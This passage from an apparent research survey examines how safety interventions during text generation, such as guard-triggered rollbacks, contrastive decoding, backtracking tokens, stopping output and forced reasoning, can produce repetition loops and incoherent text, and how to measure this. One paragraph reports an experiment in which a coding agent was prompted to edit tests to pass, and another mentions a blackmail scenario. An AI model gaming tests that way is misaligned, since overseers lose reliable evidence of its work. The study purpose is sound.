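A judge model, a language model that rates other models' output, can detect nonsense that phrase counts miss. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that activation steering made text less coherent in ways the usual tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict. A model can keep scoring well on short test questions and still become incoherent in a long response.

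A researcher can't tell from a coherence score alone what went wrong. *Model vs. User* (2026) also reports a repetitiveness score, which rose from 0.09 to 0.74 for a Qwen model under one kind of steering. The large increases occurred in the conditions where coherence collapsed, so repetition was at least part of the problem. Other judges look only for specific failures. The one in *Agent MechSuits* (2026) flags verbatim or near-verbatim loops and text that breaks off mid-sentence without recovering.

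The share of responses that reach the length limit can be measured without a judge, but it includes long answers that are not degenerate. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that transcribe scanned pages, excludes these answers from its degeneration rate by counting only responses that both reach the limit and contain repeated n-grams. On 496 pages, the rate ranged from 0.20% (one page) to 52.02% for one fine-tuned version of a small Gemma model.

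This rate leaves out loops that end on their own. That made little difference for Phi-4-mini in Chen and Wang's structured tasks, where 119 of 121 looping responses ran to the limit. But when they gave Qwen3-4B a sampler designed to break loops, 8 of 360 responses still contained a loop and none reached the limit. Chen and Wang also report the share of generated tokens inside loops, which accounts for how long the loops last. For Qwen3-4B, it was 12.4% with the default sampler and 0.2% with the loop-breaking one.

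To measure abrupt endings, a researcher has to know why each response stopped. *MamaReason* (2026) records the length limit, exact repetition and end-of-turn markers separately. If an end-of-turn marker is present, the model ended the response itself. A missing full stop is a poor test for an abrupt ending, because lists, tables and code often end without one. A response can also end on a complete sentence but leave out half the answer. For tasks with a countable result, Chen and Wang compare the number of distinct items in the answer with the number requested.

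None of these measures reliably detects persona drift. Researchers measure it in other ways, such as by rating expressed frustration or by tracking a model's position along the Assistant Axis, a direction in its activations.

### A loop detector and its errors

Chen and Wang count a response as looping if a span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and the copies cover at least 60 tokens in total. A 12-token sentence therefore counts after 5 copies, while a 4-token phrase needs 15.

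The thresholds affect the count. In a pooled set of 1,780 responses, this rule found 233 loops, a looser rule of 3 copies and 30 tokens found 309, and a stricter one of 10 copies and 150 tokens found 169. The comparison between samplers was more stable, with a repetition penalty reducing the number of loops by 46% to 58%, depending on the rule.

Results from different papers are harder to compare because the papers use different rules to detect loops. Pipis and colleagues require the same 30-token sequence to appear 20 times, so a 12-token sentence repeated without a break would have to fill about 258 tokens to count, compared with 60 under Chen and Wang's rule. But the 30-token rule can catch repetitions with other text between them.

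Both rules miss semantic loops, in which the model repeats an idea in new words. This invented example makes no progress but never repeats a sentence: "A mat would stop people slipping. So the answer is a mat. Since slipping is the problem, a mat solves it. What prevents slipping? A mat does." Pipis and colleagues describe a real case in which a model had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

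A semantic loop can come before a verbatim one. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a looping response into 200 groups by the model's internal activations. The response began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, and only later repeated word for word. An exact-match detector therefore detects such a loop only after it has begun. If a safety system intervenes between the two stages, a researcher could blame it for a loop that had already started.

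*TRACER* (2026) proposes a repetition score that also compares passages by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The score could catch some semantic loops, but a summary that restates an earlier point could also score high.

The detector also flags repetition that the user asked for. If a user asks for the line "I will clear the ice before anyone walks here." eight times, the correct response is a run of about 80 tokens that meets every part of the rule. Chen and Wang tested twelve prompts of this kind, and Llama-3.1-8B complied in 95% of cases with its default sampler. An intervention that stopped the model from complying would lower the loop count and look like an improvement. Evaluators should keep such prompts separate and check whether each response contains the right number of copies.

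### Comparing continuations of the same text

Even a perfect loop detector would not show whether an intervention caused a loop. Suppose 6% of the responses that a guard model flags contain loops, compared with 1% of the others. The flagged responses might have looped just as often without the intervention.

Guards interrupt some kinds of responses more often than others. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that a guard can learn the vocabulary of a sensitive subject instead of the boundary between safe and unsafe text, and then interrupt harmless responses on that subject. A guard that checks every sentence also has more chances to flag a long response. The false-positive measure in *SentGuard* reflects this by counting an alarm at any point in the response. Long responses also have more room for loops, and a guard may react to text that is already starting to break down.

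In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents. Records of past runs can suggest where to intervene, but cannot by themselves show what effect an intervention would have. They solve this by deciding at random whether to intervene at each eligible point in a run.

In one experiment, a coding agent that had failed a test received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the results suggest that the effect of an intervention can depend on when it happens.

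Researchers who study text generation can copy a partial response and continue it many times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models in *Thought Branches*, typically sampling 100 continuations from each point. To test a safety intervention, a researcher can save the partial response when the guard fires and run four versions from that point. The last column of the table shows what the researcher learns by comparing each version with the one above it.

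| Version | What happens at the fork | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The model continues | |
| Pause and resume | The software stops and restarts with the same text | Effect of the pause itself |
| Neutral edit | The software makes a harmless change of equal length | Effect of any change of that size |
| Intervention | The safety system acts as designed | Effect specific to this intervention |

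The difference between the version with the intervention and the untouched version is the intervention's total effect on the response. All four versions need the same sampling settings and the same limit on new tokens, or one will have more room to loop. They should also run offline, because the untouched continuation may contain the harmful content that the guard was meant to stop.

The pause needs its own control because stopping and restarting can change the model's input even when the text looks the same. *TokTier* (2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "pipe" and resumes with "line". The model receives two tokens if the software encodes the parts separately, but only one if it encodes the whole word.

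Such changes can arise without anyone editing the text. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) converted model outputs to text and back, then compared the resulting tokens with the originals. For one small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, the tokens differed in 4.1% to 5.2% of responses. Chen and Wang turned off key-value cache reuse in one check because reusing the cache shifted the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens by up to 0.14, a change of about 15% in their probabilities.

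The neutral edit should match the intervention except in its safety content. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore text they would not have written. In their blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. If a safety system inserts a fixed apology, a suitable neutral edit is therefore another fixed sentence, such as a remark about how the answer is organized. For activation steering, the researcher could add a vector of the same magnitude in a random direction. For a token ban, they could ban equally likely tokens unrelated to safety.

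The researcher also has to decide whether to leave the guard on after its first intervention. Switching it off isolates the effect of that one action. Leaving it on better predicts what users will experience, including the effect of several apologies in a row.

Forking is harder for agents that act on outside systems, because nobody can copy a customer or take back a sent email. Random assignment still works for these agents. In a simulated customer-service task, Sawarni and colleagues used randomized runs to predict the effects of nine rules for when to review an agent's actions. They then tested each rule directly, and eight of the nine results fell within the predicted range.

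### Changing the strength and removing the intervention

If an intervention damages the text, a stronger version should usually damage it more. A researcher can test this by varying the steering strength, the number of banned tokens or the number of inserted apologies. At a strength of zero, the results should match those of the pause-and-resume version, and any difference points to a fault in the software.

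Damage may not increase smoothly with the strength of an intervention, since a slightly stronger one can remove the last position in a loop where the text could still vary. The direction of the intervention can also affect repetition. In *Model vs. User*, steering a Qwen model toward the value of power made its text much more repetitive, while steering it in the opposite direction with the same method did not.

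The next test is to switch the intervention off partway through and let the model continue. If the text recovers, the damage depended on the intervention still being active. If the loop continues, the context or the cache is now sustaining it. After activation steering, the cache still holds what the model computed while the steering was on, so the researcher can rebuild the cache from the text with steering off and run the continuation again. If the loop persists, the repeated words alone are enough to sustain it.

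The reverse test deletes the damaged text but leaves the intervention on, to see whether a new loop forms. The continuation has to be long enough for the deleted text's content to return, because Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often later restate the content of a deleted sentence.

### Rare loops need many samples

Suppose that 8 of 400 untouched continuations loop, and 20 of 400 altered ones do. The rates are 2% and 5%, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

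√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.013

or 1.3 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.3, or about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The intervention probably does increase looping, but the increase could be trivial or could nearly quadruple the rate. With 100 continuations in each version and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points, and the researcher could not tell whether there was any effect.

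Continuations of the same partial response are not independent evidence about responses in general. If one partial response produced all 12 extra loops, those loops are little evidence that the intervention causes looping in others. A better analysis calculates the difference in loop rate within each partial response and bases the confidence interval on how much these differences vary.

Finding no loops is weaker evidence than it seems. With 0 loops in 400 independent continuations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 per million responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2%, a researcher would need about 23,500 continuations from each version.

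Harder prompts make loops more frequent and so easier to study. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 tasks that provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, compared with 6.67% of 2025 AIME problems. A test on such prompts can show whether an intervention makes looping more likely, but not how often users will see it. Researchers can also use Chen and Wang's survival formula to calculate how an intervention changes the chance that a model leaves a loop.

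Testing many measures, strengths and models also produces false findings. If 20 independent comparisons have no real effects, on average one of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, and recommend confirming promising results in a new experiment with the comparisons chosen in advance.

### Errors by judge models

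A judge model's mistakes can outnumber the damaged responses it is looking for. Its sensitivity is the share of damaged responses that it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound responses that it correctly passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw rate from a judge is biased and that researchers can correct it if they know these two numbers. The standard correction is

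true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% replaces the perfect loop count in the earlier example. Because it wrongly flags 5% of the sound continuations, it would flag 6.7% of the untouched continuations as damaged, when the true rate is 2%, and 9.25% of the altered ones, when the true rate is 5%. The formula recovers the true rates on average, but the false alarms still add noise. The corrected difference is again 3 points, but its 95% interval now runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the experiment is inconclusive even if the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly.

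The correction also fails if the judge makes different errors on the two versions. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge is 3 percentage points less likely to identify good outputs from the changed system, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

This could easily happen with safety interventions, because an inserted apology may look odd to a judge even if the rest of the response is fine. If specificity fell from 95% to 92% on altered responses and the true damage rate stayed at 2%, the measured rate would still rise by 2.9 points, which is almost as large as the real effect in the example.

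Human labels for a sample of responses from each version can reveal such a difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one set of error rates fits every system, and warns that in close comparisons a modest remaining bias can make the worse system look better. For verbatim loops, a fixed rule like Chen and Wang's is a safer main measure because it treats a repeated span the same way in every version. The judge is needed only for semantic loops and incoherent text, which the rule cannot detect.

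## Reweighting words, stopping a response and rolling it back

Researchers have tested three ways to intervene in a response without changing the model's internal layers: reweighting candidates for the next word, deleting recent text and stopping the output. They usually report the share of harmful responses and a judge model's quality rating, but that rating doesn't distinguish repetition loops from other kinds of damage.

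### Subtracting an unsafe model's preferences

In contrastive decoding, the main model and the deliberately unsafe model both favor ordinary language, so subtracting α times the unsafe model's logits also weakens that preference. The method assumes that the two models differ mainly in how they respond to harmful requests.

Suppose only two words are possible, an ordinary one and an odd one, and both models favor the ordinary word by 4 logits. On its own, the main model picks the ordinary word with a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or 98%. With α at 1, the ordinary word's advantage is 4 − 4 = 0 and its probability falls to 50%, although neither model's logits indicated a safety reason to avoid it. Smaller values of α do less harm at each step, but the harm can add up over the many such choices in a response.

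| α | Remaining advantage, in logits | Probability of the ordinary word | Chance of 20 ordinary words in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 in a million |

The problem is worse when the subtraction covers the full vocabulary. With α at 1, a token's new probability is proportional to the main model's probability divided by the unsafe model's. A word that both models give 90% has a ratio of 1. A token that the main model gives one in a million and the unsafe model gives one in ten million has a ratio of 10, so it becomes ten times as likely as the ordinary word. Top-p sampling normally discards such rare tokens, but it can't if it runs after the subtraction, when the rare token is already near the top of the list.

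Hu and colleagues sampled in that order in a pilot study for CARE. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the unsafe model was an "uncensored" version of it, instructed to be unhelpful and dishonest and to obey every command. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. On prompts that the main model had answered safely without intervention, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. This score is a win rate out of 100, based on GPT-4o's comparison of each response with one it had written itself, with clear wins and losses counting three times as much as narrow ones.

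A score near 0 means the judge almost always preferred the other response. Gibberish, endless repetition and needless refusals could all produce such a score, so the pilot does not show that contrastive decoding causes loops. Hu and colleagues did not report a loop rate, and their mild repetition penalty of 1.05 may have prevented some loops.

Judging by the arithmetic, full subtraction is more likely to produce incoherent text than loops. In a loop, both models receive the same repeated words and should both give the next one a probability near 1. If both score the loop token 7 logits above its best alternative, its probability is 99.9% before the subtraction and 50% afterward. With α at 0.25 it is still 99.5%, so weak subtraction would leave a loop mostly intact. Subtraction could even prolong a loop if the unsafe model gives a high probability to the word that leads out of it, because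 lowering that word's score can produce the lock that Chen and Wang describe.

Some of the fall in harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55% may reflect broken text rather than better behavior. The classifier that counted these responses had instructions to ignore vague or very short examples of harm, so it could count broken text as harmless.

Other strong changes to the logits can also damage fluent text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a repetition penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with steadily worse syntax. At 1.15 the code was unaffected. The 1.30 penalty also changed the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus", because it made the usual wording less likely. A developer who adds a strong penalty to prevent loops could therefore garble the refusals that a safety system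 relies on.

### Limiting which words change, and when

SafeDecoding is an earlier method that restricts both the words a system can promote and the part of the response it can change. As Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe it, a developer first fine-tunes a copy of the main model to be safer. At each step, the software lists the most likely tokens from both models and keeps only those that appear on both lists. It lengthens the lists until they share a minimum number of tokens. It then scores each remaining token:

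new score = main model's probability + α × (safer model's probability − main model's probability)

The second term is zero wherever the models agree. If both give the ordinary word 98%, its score is 0.98 for any value of α. The software then has to turn the scores into probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to one leaves the word at 98%, but applying softmax, which Wang and colleagues mention as an option, would lower it to 72% in the two-word example.

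SafeDecoding changes only the first few tokens, to save computation and protect quality. That may be enough when a refusal depends on the opening words, such as "I cannot". The main model generates the rest of the response alone, so the method can't keep distorting the text, but it also can't respond to harm that first appears later.

Wang and colleagues wanted protection throughout the response without running a second large model, so they used a small, safety-trained model as the draft model in speculative sampling. The small model proposes several tokens, the large one checks them all at once, and the system discards everything after the first rejected token. This can speed up generation because checking tokens is faster than writing them.

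Using a small model directly in the SafeDecoding formula worked badly. When a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model guided a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a high α sharply lowered scores on school mathematics problems, while a low α gave too little protection. The small model was safer but less capable, and the formula carried both differences into the larger model's output.

The method switches between two rules according to the match ratio, the share of output tokens that the small model proposed and the system accepted. The software calculates this ratio for each group of seven tokens. The ratio is high on harmless requests, where the two models tend to write similar things, and falls if the large model complies with a harmful request while the small one refuses.

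When the ratio is high, the software uses tokens that both models rank highly. If none of the large model's top few choices is among them, it uses the large model's own list instead. When the ratio is low, it pools the top tokens from both models, so the response can become a refusal even if the large model ranks the necessary words low. The two models' predictions become more alike as the response grows, because both are continuing the same text, so the software adjusts its threshold over time.

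Wang and colleagues report that the combined system was safer, stayed helpful on harmless requests and ran faster than the large model alone. But pooling the lists lets the small model directly influence the wording, and smaller models repeated themselves more in several of the experiments on loops. Anyone testing this design should therefore count loops separately in text generated under the pooled rule.

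A third method, Args decoding, lets the guard model adjust the scores of the main model's ten most likely tokens and bans all others. When Hu and colleagues applied it to every token at its highest strength, quality was 53.12, compared with 0.01 for contrastive decoding. This fits the idea that most of the damage comes from promoting words the main model would almost never produce. But Args decoding also improved safety less, leaving 11.59% of responses harmful, so it may have preserved quality partly because it was a weaker intervention.

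### CARE's rollback cycle

CARE intervenes only after an alarm, and most harmless responses should therefore pass through unchanged. With the settings in the main experiment, the cycle works as follows:

1. The model writes into the hidden 40-token buffer, and older tokens move on to the user's screen.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the user's request and the whole response so far, including the hidden part.
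3. If the guard flags the response, the system deletes the 40 tokens in the buffer and restores the key-value cache to its state before them.
4. The system applies an intervention while the model refills the buffer, and the guard checks the result.
5. If the guard still objects, the system tries again, up to the limit of five attempts (200 replacement tokens), and then lets generation proceed.

The intervention in step 4 can be contrastive decoding, Args decoding, a plain retry or an inserted self-criticism. To get the self-criticism, the system prompts the model separately with the user's request and the flagged response. The flagged text influences the criticism but does not return to the context in which the model continues its answer. If the criticism is longer than 40 tokens, the system keeps only the first 40. The model then continues from the end of the criticism, or from wherever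 it was cut off.

The rollback also has a fixed length, so the remaining text can stop mid-sentence and may still contain the start of the harmful passage. Suppose a dangerous instruction begins 60 tokens before the guard reacts. The system deletes the last 40 tokens and leaves the first 20 on the user's screen and in the context. The next attempt then continues from the start of the same instruction.

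If the guard rejects a refilled buffer, the next rollback deletes the apology with it. If the guard accepts the buffer, the apology stays, and apologies accumulate when the guard then flags later text, as happened twice in the response about finding where a girl lived.

If a later alarm comes at the next check, 20 tokens after an accepted refill, the rollback deletes those 20 tokens and the last 20 of the refill. The first 20 tokens of the old apology survive, and the system adds a new apology right after them. The context now contains two almost identical openings about 20 tokens apart, the kind of pattern that copying heads pick up. This follows from the buffer size and checking interval, but nobody appears to have tested how often it leads to a loop.

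A designer could avoid the pattern by deleting the old apology back to its first word or by varying the wording. When Hu and colleagues replaced the opening "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" with "wait", 4.44% of responses were harmful, against 4.53% with the original, and quality fell by only about a point. The exact phrase therefore seems to matter little for safety, so a system could use a different one each time.

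### What the results say about damaged text

Using an intervention only after a rollback gave safer and better responses than using it on every token. The table shows results for contrastive decoding and Args decoding at full strength, and for several methods that don't change the logits.

| Intervention | When it acts | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
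| Contrastive decoding | After a rollback | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Args decoding | Every token | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| Args decoding | After a rollback | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Plain retry | After a rollback | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Fixed apology opening only | After a rollback | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| Self-criticism with the fixed opening | After a rollback | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The same classifier served as the guard during generation and as the final judge of harm. If it missed a harmful passage, CARE let the passage through and the evaluation counted it as harmless, so the true harm rates are probably higher than those in the table. An independent classifier would give a fairer comparison with the methods that act on every token, because those methods did not use the grading classifier to correct their output.

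The quality scores are averages over all responses, including those the guard never interrupted. Hu and colleagues don't report a separate score for the interrupted ones, but their waiting times allow a rough estimate of their number. With contrastive decoding after a rollback, users waited for an average of 57.71 tokens. The first buffer accounts for 40 of these, and each intervention adds 40 more, so there were about 0.44 interventions per response. Each response could have at most five, so between roughly 9% and 44% of responses had at least one.

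Quality with this method was 8.7 points lower than with a plain retry. All responses may have become slightly worse, or about 15% of them may have fallen from the average score to zero. The second explanation is possible because the share of interrupted responses could be well above 15%. The overall score of 49.63 is therefore compatible with serious damage to the responses on which contrastive decoding was used.

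A version of CARE that uses less computation rolls back once, after the first alarm, then leaves contrastive decoding on for the rest of the response and makes no more checks. At full strength, its quality score was 45.41, about four points below the full cycle's, as one would expect if the subtraction damages text for as long as it remains active. Harmful responses fell further, to 3.54%, but some of that improvement may again come from text too broken for the classifier to count as harmful. At a strength of 0.75, this version was worse on both measures, with 9.57% of responses harmful, compared with 7.32% for the full cycle.

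Deleting more text worked better than making more attempts. With a 20-token buffer and up to 28 attempts, the share of harmful responses levelled off at about 4.5%. Larger buffers with a single attempt lowered it to about 1%. Quality declined gradually in both cases. A larger buffer is more likely to reach back to where the harmful passage began, and a single attempt can insert only one apology. However, larger buffers also make the user wait longer for the first words to appear.

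### Models that learn to take text back

CARE relies on outside software to delete text, but other researchers have trained models to retract text themselves. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the vocabularies of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. When a model produces this token, it starts its response again. The software removes everything up to and including the token before showing the response to the user.

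Training had two stages. In the first, the models learned from examples in which an unsafe beginning is followed by a reset and a safe response. The training did not reward them for writing the unsafe beginning. In the second, the models learned from ranked pairs of responses. An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response ranked above a fully unsafe response. A safe response also ranked above one that began safely, reset and then became unsafe, to discourage pointless resets.

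The first stage had little effect because the models still rarely used the token. After the second stage, Llama gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of 1,033 safety prompts, compared with 5.2% for a version that went through the same two stages without backtracking. (The paper's abstract gives the comparison figure as 6.1%.) For Gemma, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

The Llama model reset on 49.9% of the safety prompts, almost ten times as often as the comparison model gave an unsafe response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets are false alarms. The training may also have taught the model to start with unsafe text more often, because the second stage favored some responses that did so and then reset. In one of the paper's examples, the model discards only the word "Sure".

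These resets added about a second to the wait for the first visible word and reduced the output of useful text by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 recovered most of the lost speed and kept safety at a similar level. This is also reweighting, but it directly changes the logit of only the reset token, which doesn't appear in ordinary prose. The relative odds of all the other words stay the same, so it can't damage fluent text the way contrastive decoding can.

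The discarded passage stays in the context while the model writes its new response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write something safer, and they found that the text after a reset was almost always safe. They designed the method for a single reset, and in the rare cases with more than one, the software shows only the text after the last reset. A developer should still log the number of resets, because the user couldn't see if the model was stuck in a loop of them.

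Restarting a long, useful response because of one bad sentence is wasteful. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to correct only the bad passage. The model writes a special token, copies the passage word for word, writes a second special token and then gives a replacement. It can then continue the response from the corrected sentence.

This leaves two copies of the harmful passage in the context, followed by a replacement that may resemble both. Training on this data also teaches the model to copy its own recent text. In the experiments on GPT-2, repetitive training data made models much more repetitive, which is a good reason to check BSAFE-trained models for loops. In BSAFE's data, though, special tokens mark exactly where the copying should start and stop, so the model may learn to copy only there.

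*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that avoids the second copy. The model names the type of violation and then produces a token that means "delete the last X tokens". The software removes those tokens from the user's screen but does not rewind the key-value cache, so the model continues with the deleted passage still in its context. On responses that needed a correction, the method used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens than BSAFE.

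If the model sets X three tokens too low, the start of the harmful sentence stays visible, and if it sets X three tokens too high, part of the previous sentence disappears. The model's context would look the same in both cases, so the visible text could contain a broken join that the model can't detect from its context alone.

The table compares what the model has in its context when it resumes writing. The entry for CARE covers the case where the flagged passage fits inside the buffer.

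| Method | Copies of the flagged passage | Other added text |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, plain retry | 0 | None |
| CARE, self-criticism | 0 | The criticism, up to 40 tokens |
| Reset token | 1 | The reset token |
| BSAFE | 2 | Two special tokens and a replacement |
| Deletion by token count | 1 | A violation label and a deletion token |

A retained passage may be no more disruptive than an inserted apology. Training a model to backtrack includes many examples of how to continue after such a passage, while CARE inserts its apology into the response of a model that was not trained for it. The methods also differ less at the next turn of a conversation if the application sends back only the text that the user saw, because the flagged passage is then no longer in the context.

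### Rewarding a coherent recovery

The 2026 method is unusual because its training takes account of the text that follows a correction. After some initial training on examples, the model writes its own responses and a second model grades them. A response that is safe from the start earns 1 point, and an unsafe one that the model fails to correct loses 1. Deleting harmless text loses 0.5. A necessary deletion earns 1 point if the result is safe, coherent and useful, and loses 0.2 otherwise.

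These values discourage broken corrections only mildly. If a model has written something harmful, it loses 0.2 points for an incoherent correction and 1 point for leaving the harmful text in place. A model that can't produce a good correction therefore still scores higher by producing a bad one. That may be a reasonable choice for safety, but it means a high average reward doesn't guarantee coherent corrections.

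Sel and colleagues found that training reduced the rate of unsafe responses to a set of harmful requests from 24–28% to 1–2%, depending on the model. When they prevented one trained model from backtracking, its rate rose from 1% to 18%. Preventing backtracking only in the middle of a response raised the rate to 7%, so corrections partway through a response accounted for part of the benefit.

Scores on general tests hardly changed. The Llama 3 8B model, for example, solved 63.1% of school mathematics problems both before and after the training. These scores are little evidence about the text that follows a correction, because solving such problems almost never requires deleting anything. Zhang and colleagues' helpfulness test has the same limitation, since their models almost never reset outside the safety prompts.

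Training a model to backtrack can also lower the quality of its responses before it makes any correction. When Sel and colleagues trained a model on the kind of data used for BSAFE, a judge preferred its responses to those of an ordinary version only 28.2% of the time. They attribute this to generic, low-quality answers in the data. When they instead built training examples from the model's own good answers, inserting harmful passages for it to correct, the figure rose to 49.4%. The earlier loss therefore came mostly from the training examples. To separate such a loss from damage caused by the corrections, researchers comparing a backtracking model with an ordinary one also need to test the backtracking model with its backtracking tokens blocked.

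Sel and colleagues also compare their method with Circuit Breakers, which interrupts a model by controlling its internal representations when it is about to produce harmful output. They report that the model produces incoherent text when Circuit Breakers triggers, but they don't say how often.

### Stopping the output

If nothing needs to follow the harmful passage, a system can stop the response there. The main difficulty is deciding to stop early enough. Many monitors are trained on complete responses but have to judge unfinished ones, which lowers their accuracy. To close this gap, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens, and used it to train a monitor that follows a response as the model writes it.

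The monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 using, on average, the first 18% of a response. F1 combines the share of cases that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless responses. If a 500-token response were stopped at 18%, the user would already have seen 90 tokens unless the output was buffered.

Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, tells developers to treat the partial text of a stopped response as incomplete and discard it. If they follow this advice and reset the conversation, neither the user nor the model has anything left to continue from.

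The exception is a streamed response with a fallback model, where the second model continues from the partial text. It receives only the first model's visible text, not its private reasoning or tool calls, so it has to finish the answer without the first model's plan. On the next turn, the developer sends back the text from both models with a marker between them, so the cut-off passage stays in the context. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model, to avoid stopping the first model again on every turn.

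Switching models partway through a response could make a loop more or less likely. The second model may be less able to continue a half-finished answer, but in the case that Pipis and colleagues describe, a larger model made progress from a context in which a smaller one got stuck. Anthropic does not publish loop rates for responses that one model starts and another finishes.

OpenAI describes a different approach for some requests to its models. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can hold back the whole response while it runs further checks. Streaming begins only if the response passes. Otherwise the request stops and the user sees no tokens. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that a response may take longer than usual for this reason, and that it continues after the check if it is safe. This approach can delay responses,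 but it keeps half-finished text from reaching the user or entering later turns.

Holding back a response is harder in a spoken conversation because a long silence is a fault. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks the conversation as it happens and can steer or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The card gives safety scores for these models, but it doesn't explain what the model's context contains after an interruption or measure whether the speech that follows is coherent.

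### Loops after a cut

A literature search found no study that measured how often a model loops after a guard has cut its response. One may exist, but the claim that such cuts cause loops currently rests on indirect evidence. The experiments on self-reinforcement show how repeated text changes later probabilities, and *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that a repetitive state can be hard to leave once the model gives each next token a probability close to 1. Neither used a guard. The response with three inserted apologies shows that a rollback system can create repetition and that the model can recover from it.

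A rollback might end some loops. Suppose a model has written the same 12-token sentence five times when the guard flags it. Deleting the last 40 tokens removes three copies and part of a fourth. Fewer than two copies remain, and the copying heads in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment switched on at about two. If the system then inserts different text, the model has a good chance of not repeating the sentence again. If it inserts an apology that is already in the context, it replaces one repeated passage with another.

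A forking experiment with CARE could measure this. Researchers could compare continuations with and without the rollback. They could also keep the rollback and change only the inserted text, using the same apology each time in one version and new wording each time in the other. All the continuations would have to run without a repetition penalty, since even a mild one could hide the difference.

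## Interrupting or prolonging a model's reasoning

Two markers separate the working from the answer in a reasoning model's output. Researchers have cut this working short, extended it and inserted messages into it, usually to save computation or improve accuracy. A safety system could do the same to any response. These experiments are a useful test case because the researchers chose when to intervene and could check most answers against a known solution. Few of the researchers looked for repetition loops. Two papers describe loops, but neither gives their frequency in its main results.

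### Forced continuation

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked problems and introduced a method called budget forcing. To prolong the model's reasoning, the software suppresses the marker that would end it and appends "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning, but after the software added "Wait", it recounted and found three.

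Forcing the model to continue reasoning raised its score on 30 AIME problems from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The benefit levelled off at about six continuations. Muennighoff and colleagues report that suppressing the marker too often can lead the model into repetitive loops.

The setup favors loops because the researchers used greedy decoding, which is prone to them, and because suppressing the marker keeps the model from ending its reasoning as it usually does. Suppose that after a finished solution the closing marker has a probability of 90%, a restatement of the answer 8% and a new check 2%. Banning the marker raises the restatement's probability to 80%, and every restatement adds another copy of the answer to the context. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest alternating between different inserted words, penalizing frequent tokens or raising the temperature, but leave these remedies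 to future work.

The inserted word also affects accuracy. When the software suppressed the marker twice and added nothing, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. With "Wait" added each time, it stayed at 93.0%. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained to prolong reasoning. The new token did better than "Wait" where "Wait" already improved accuracy, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere, so changing the token doesn't seem to help when more reasoning is no use.

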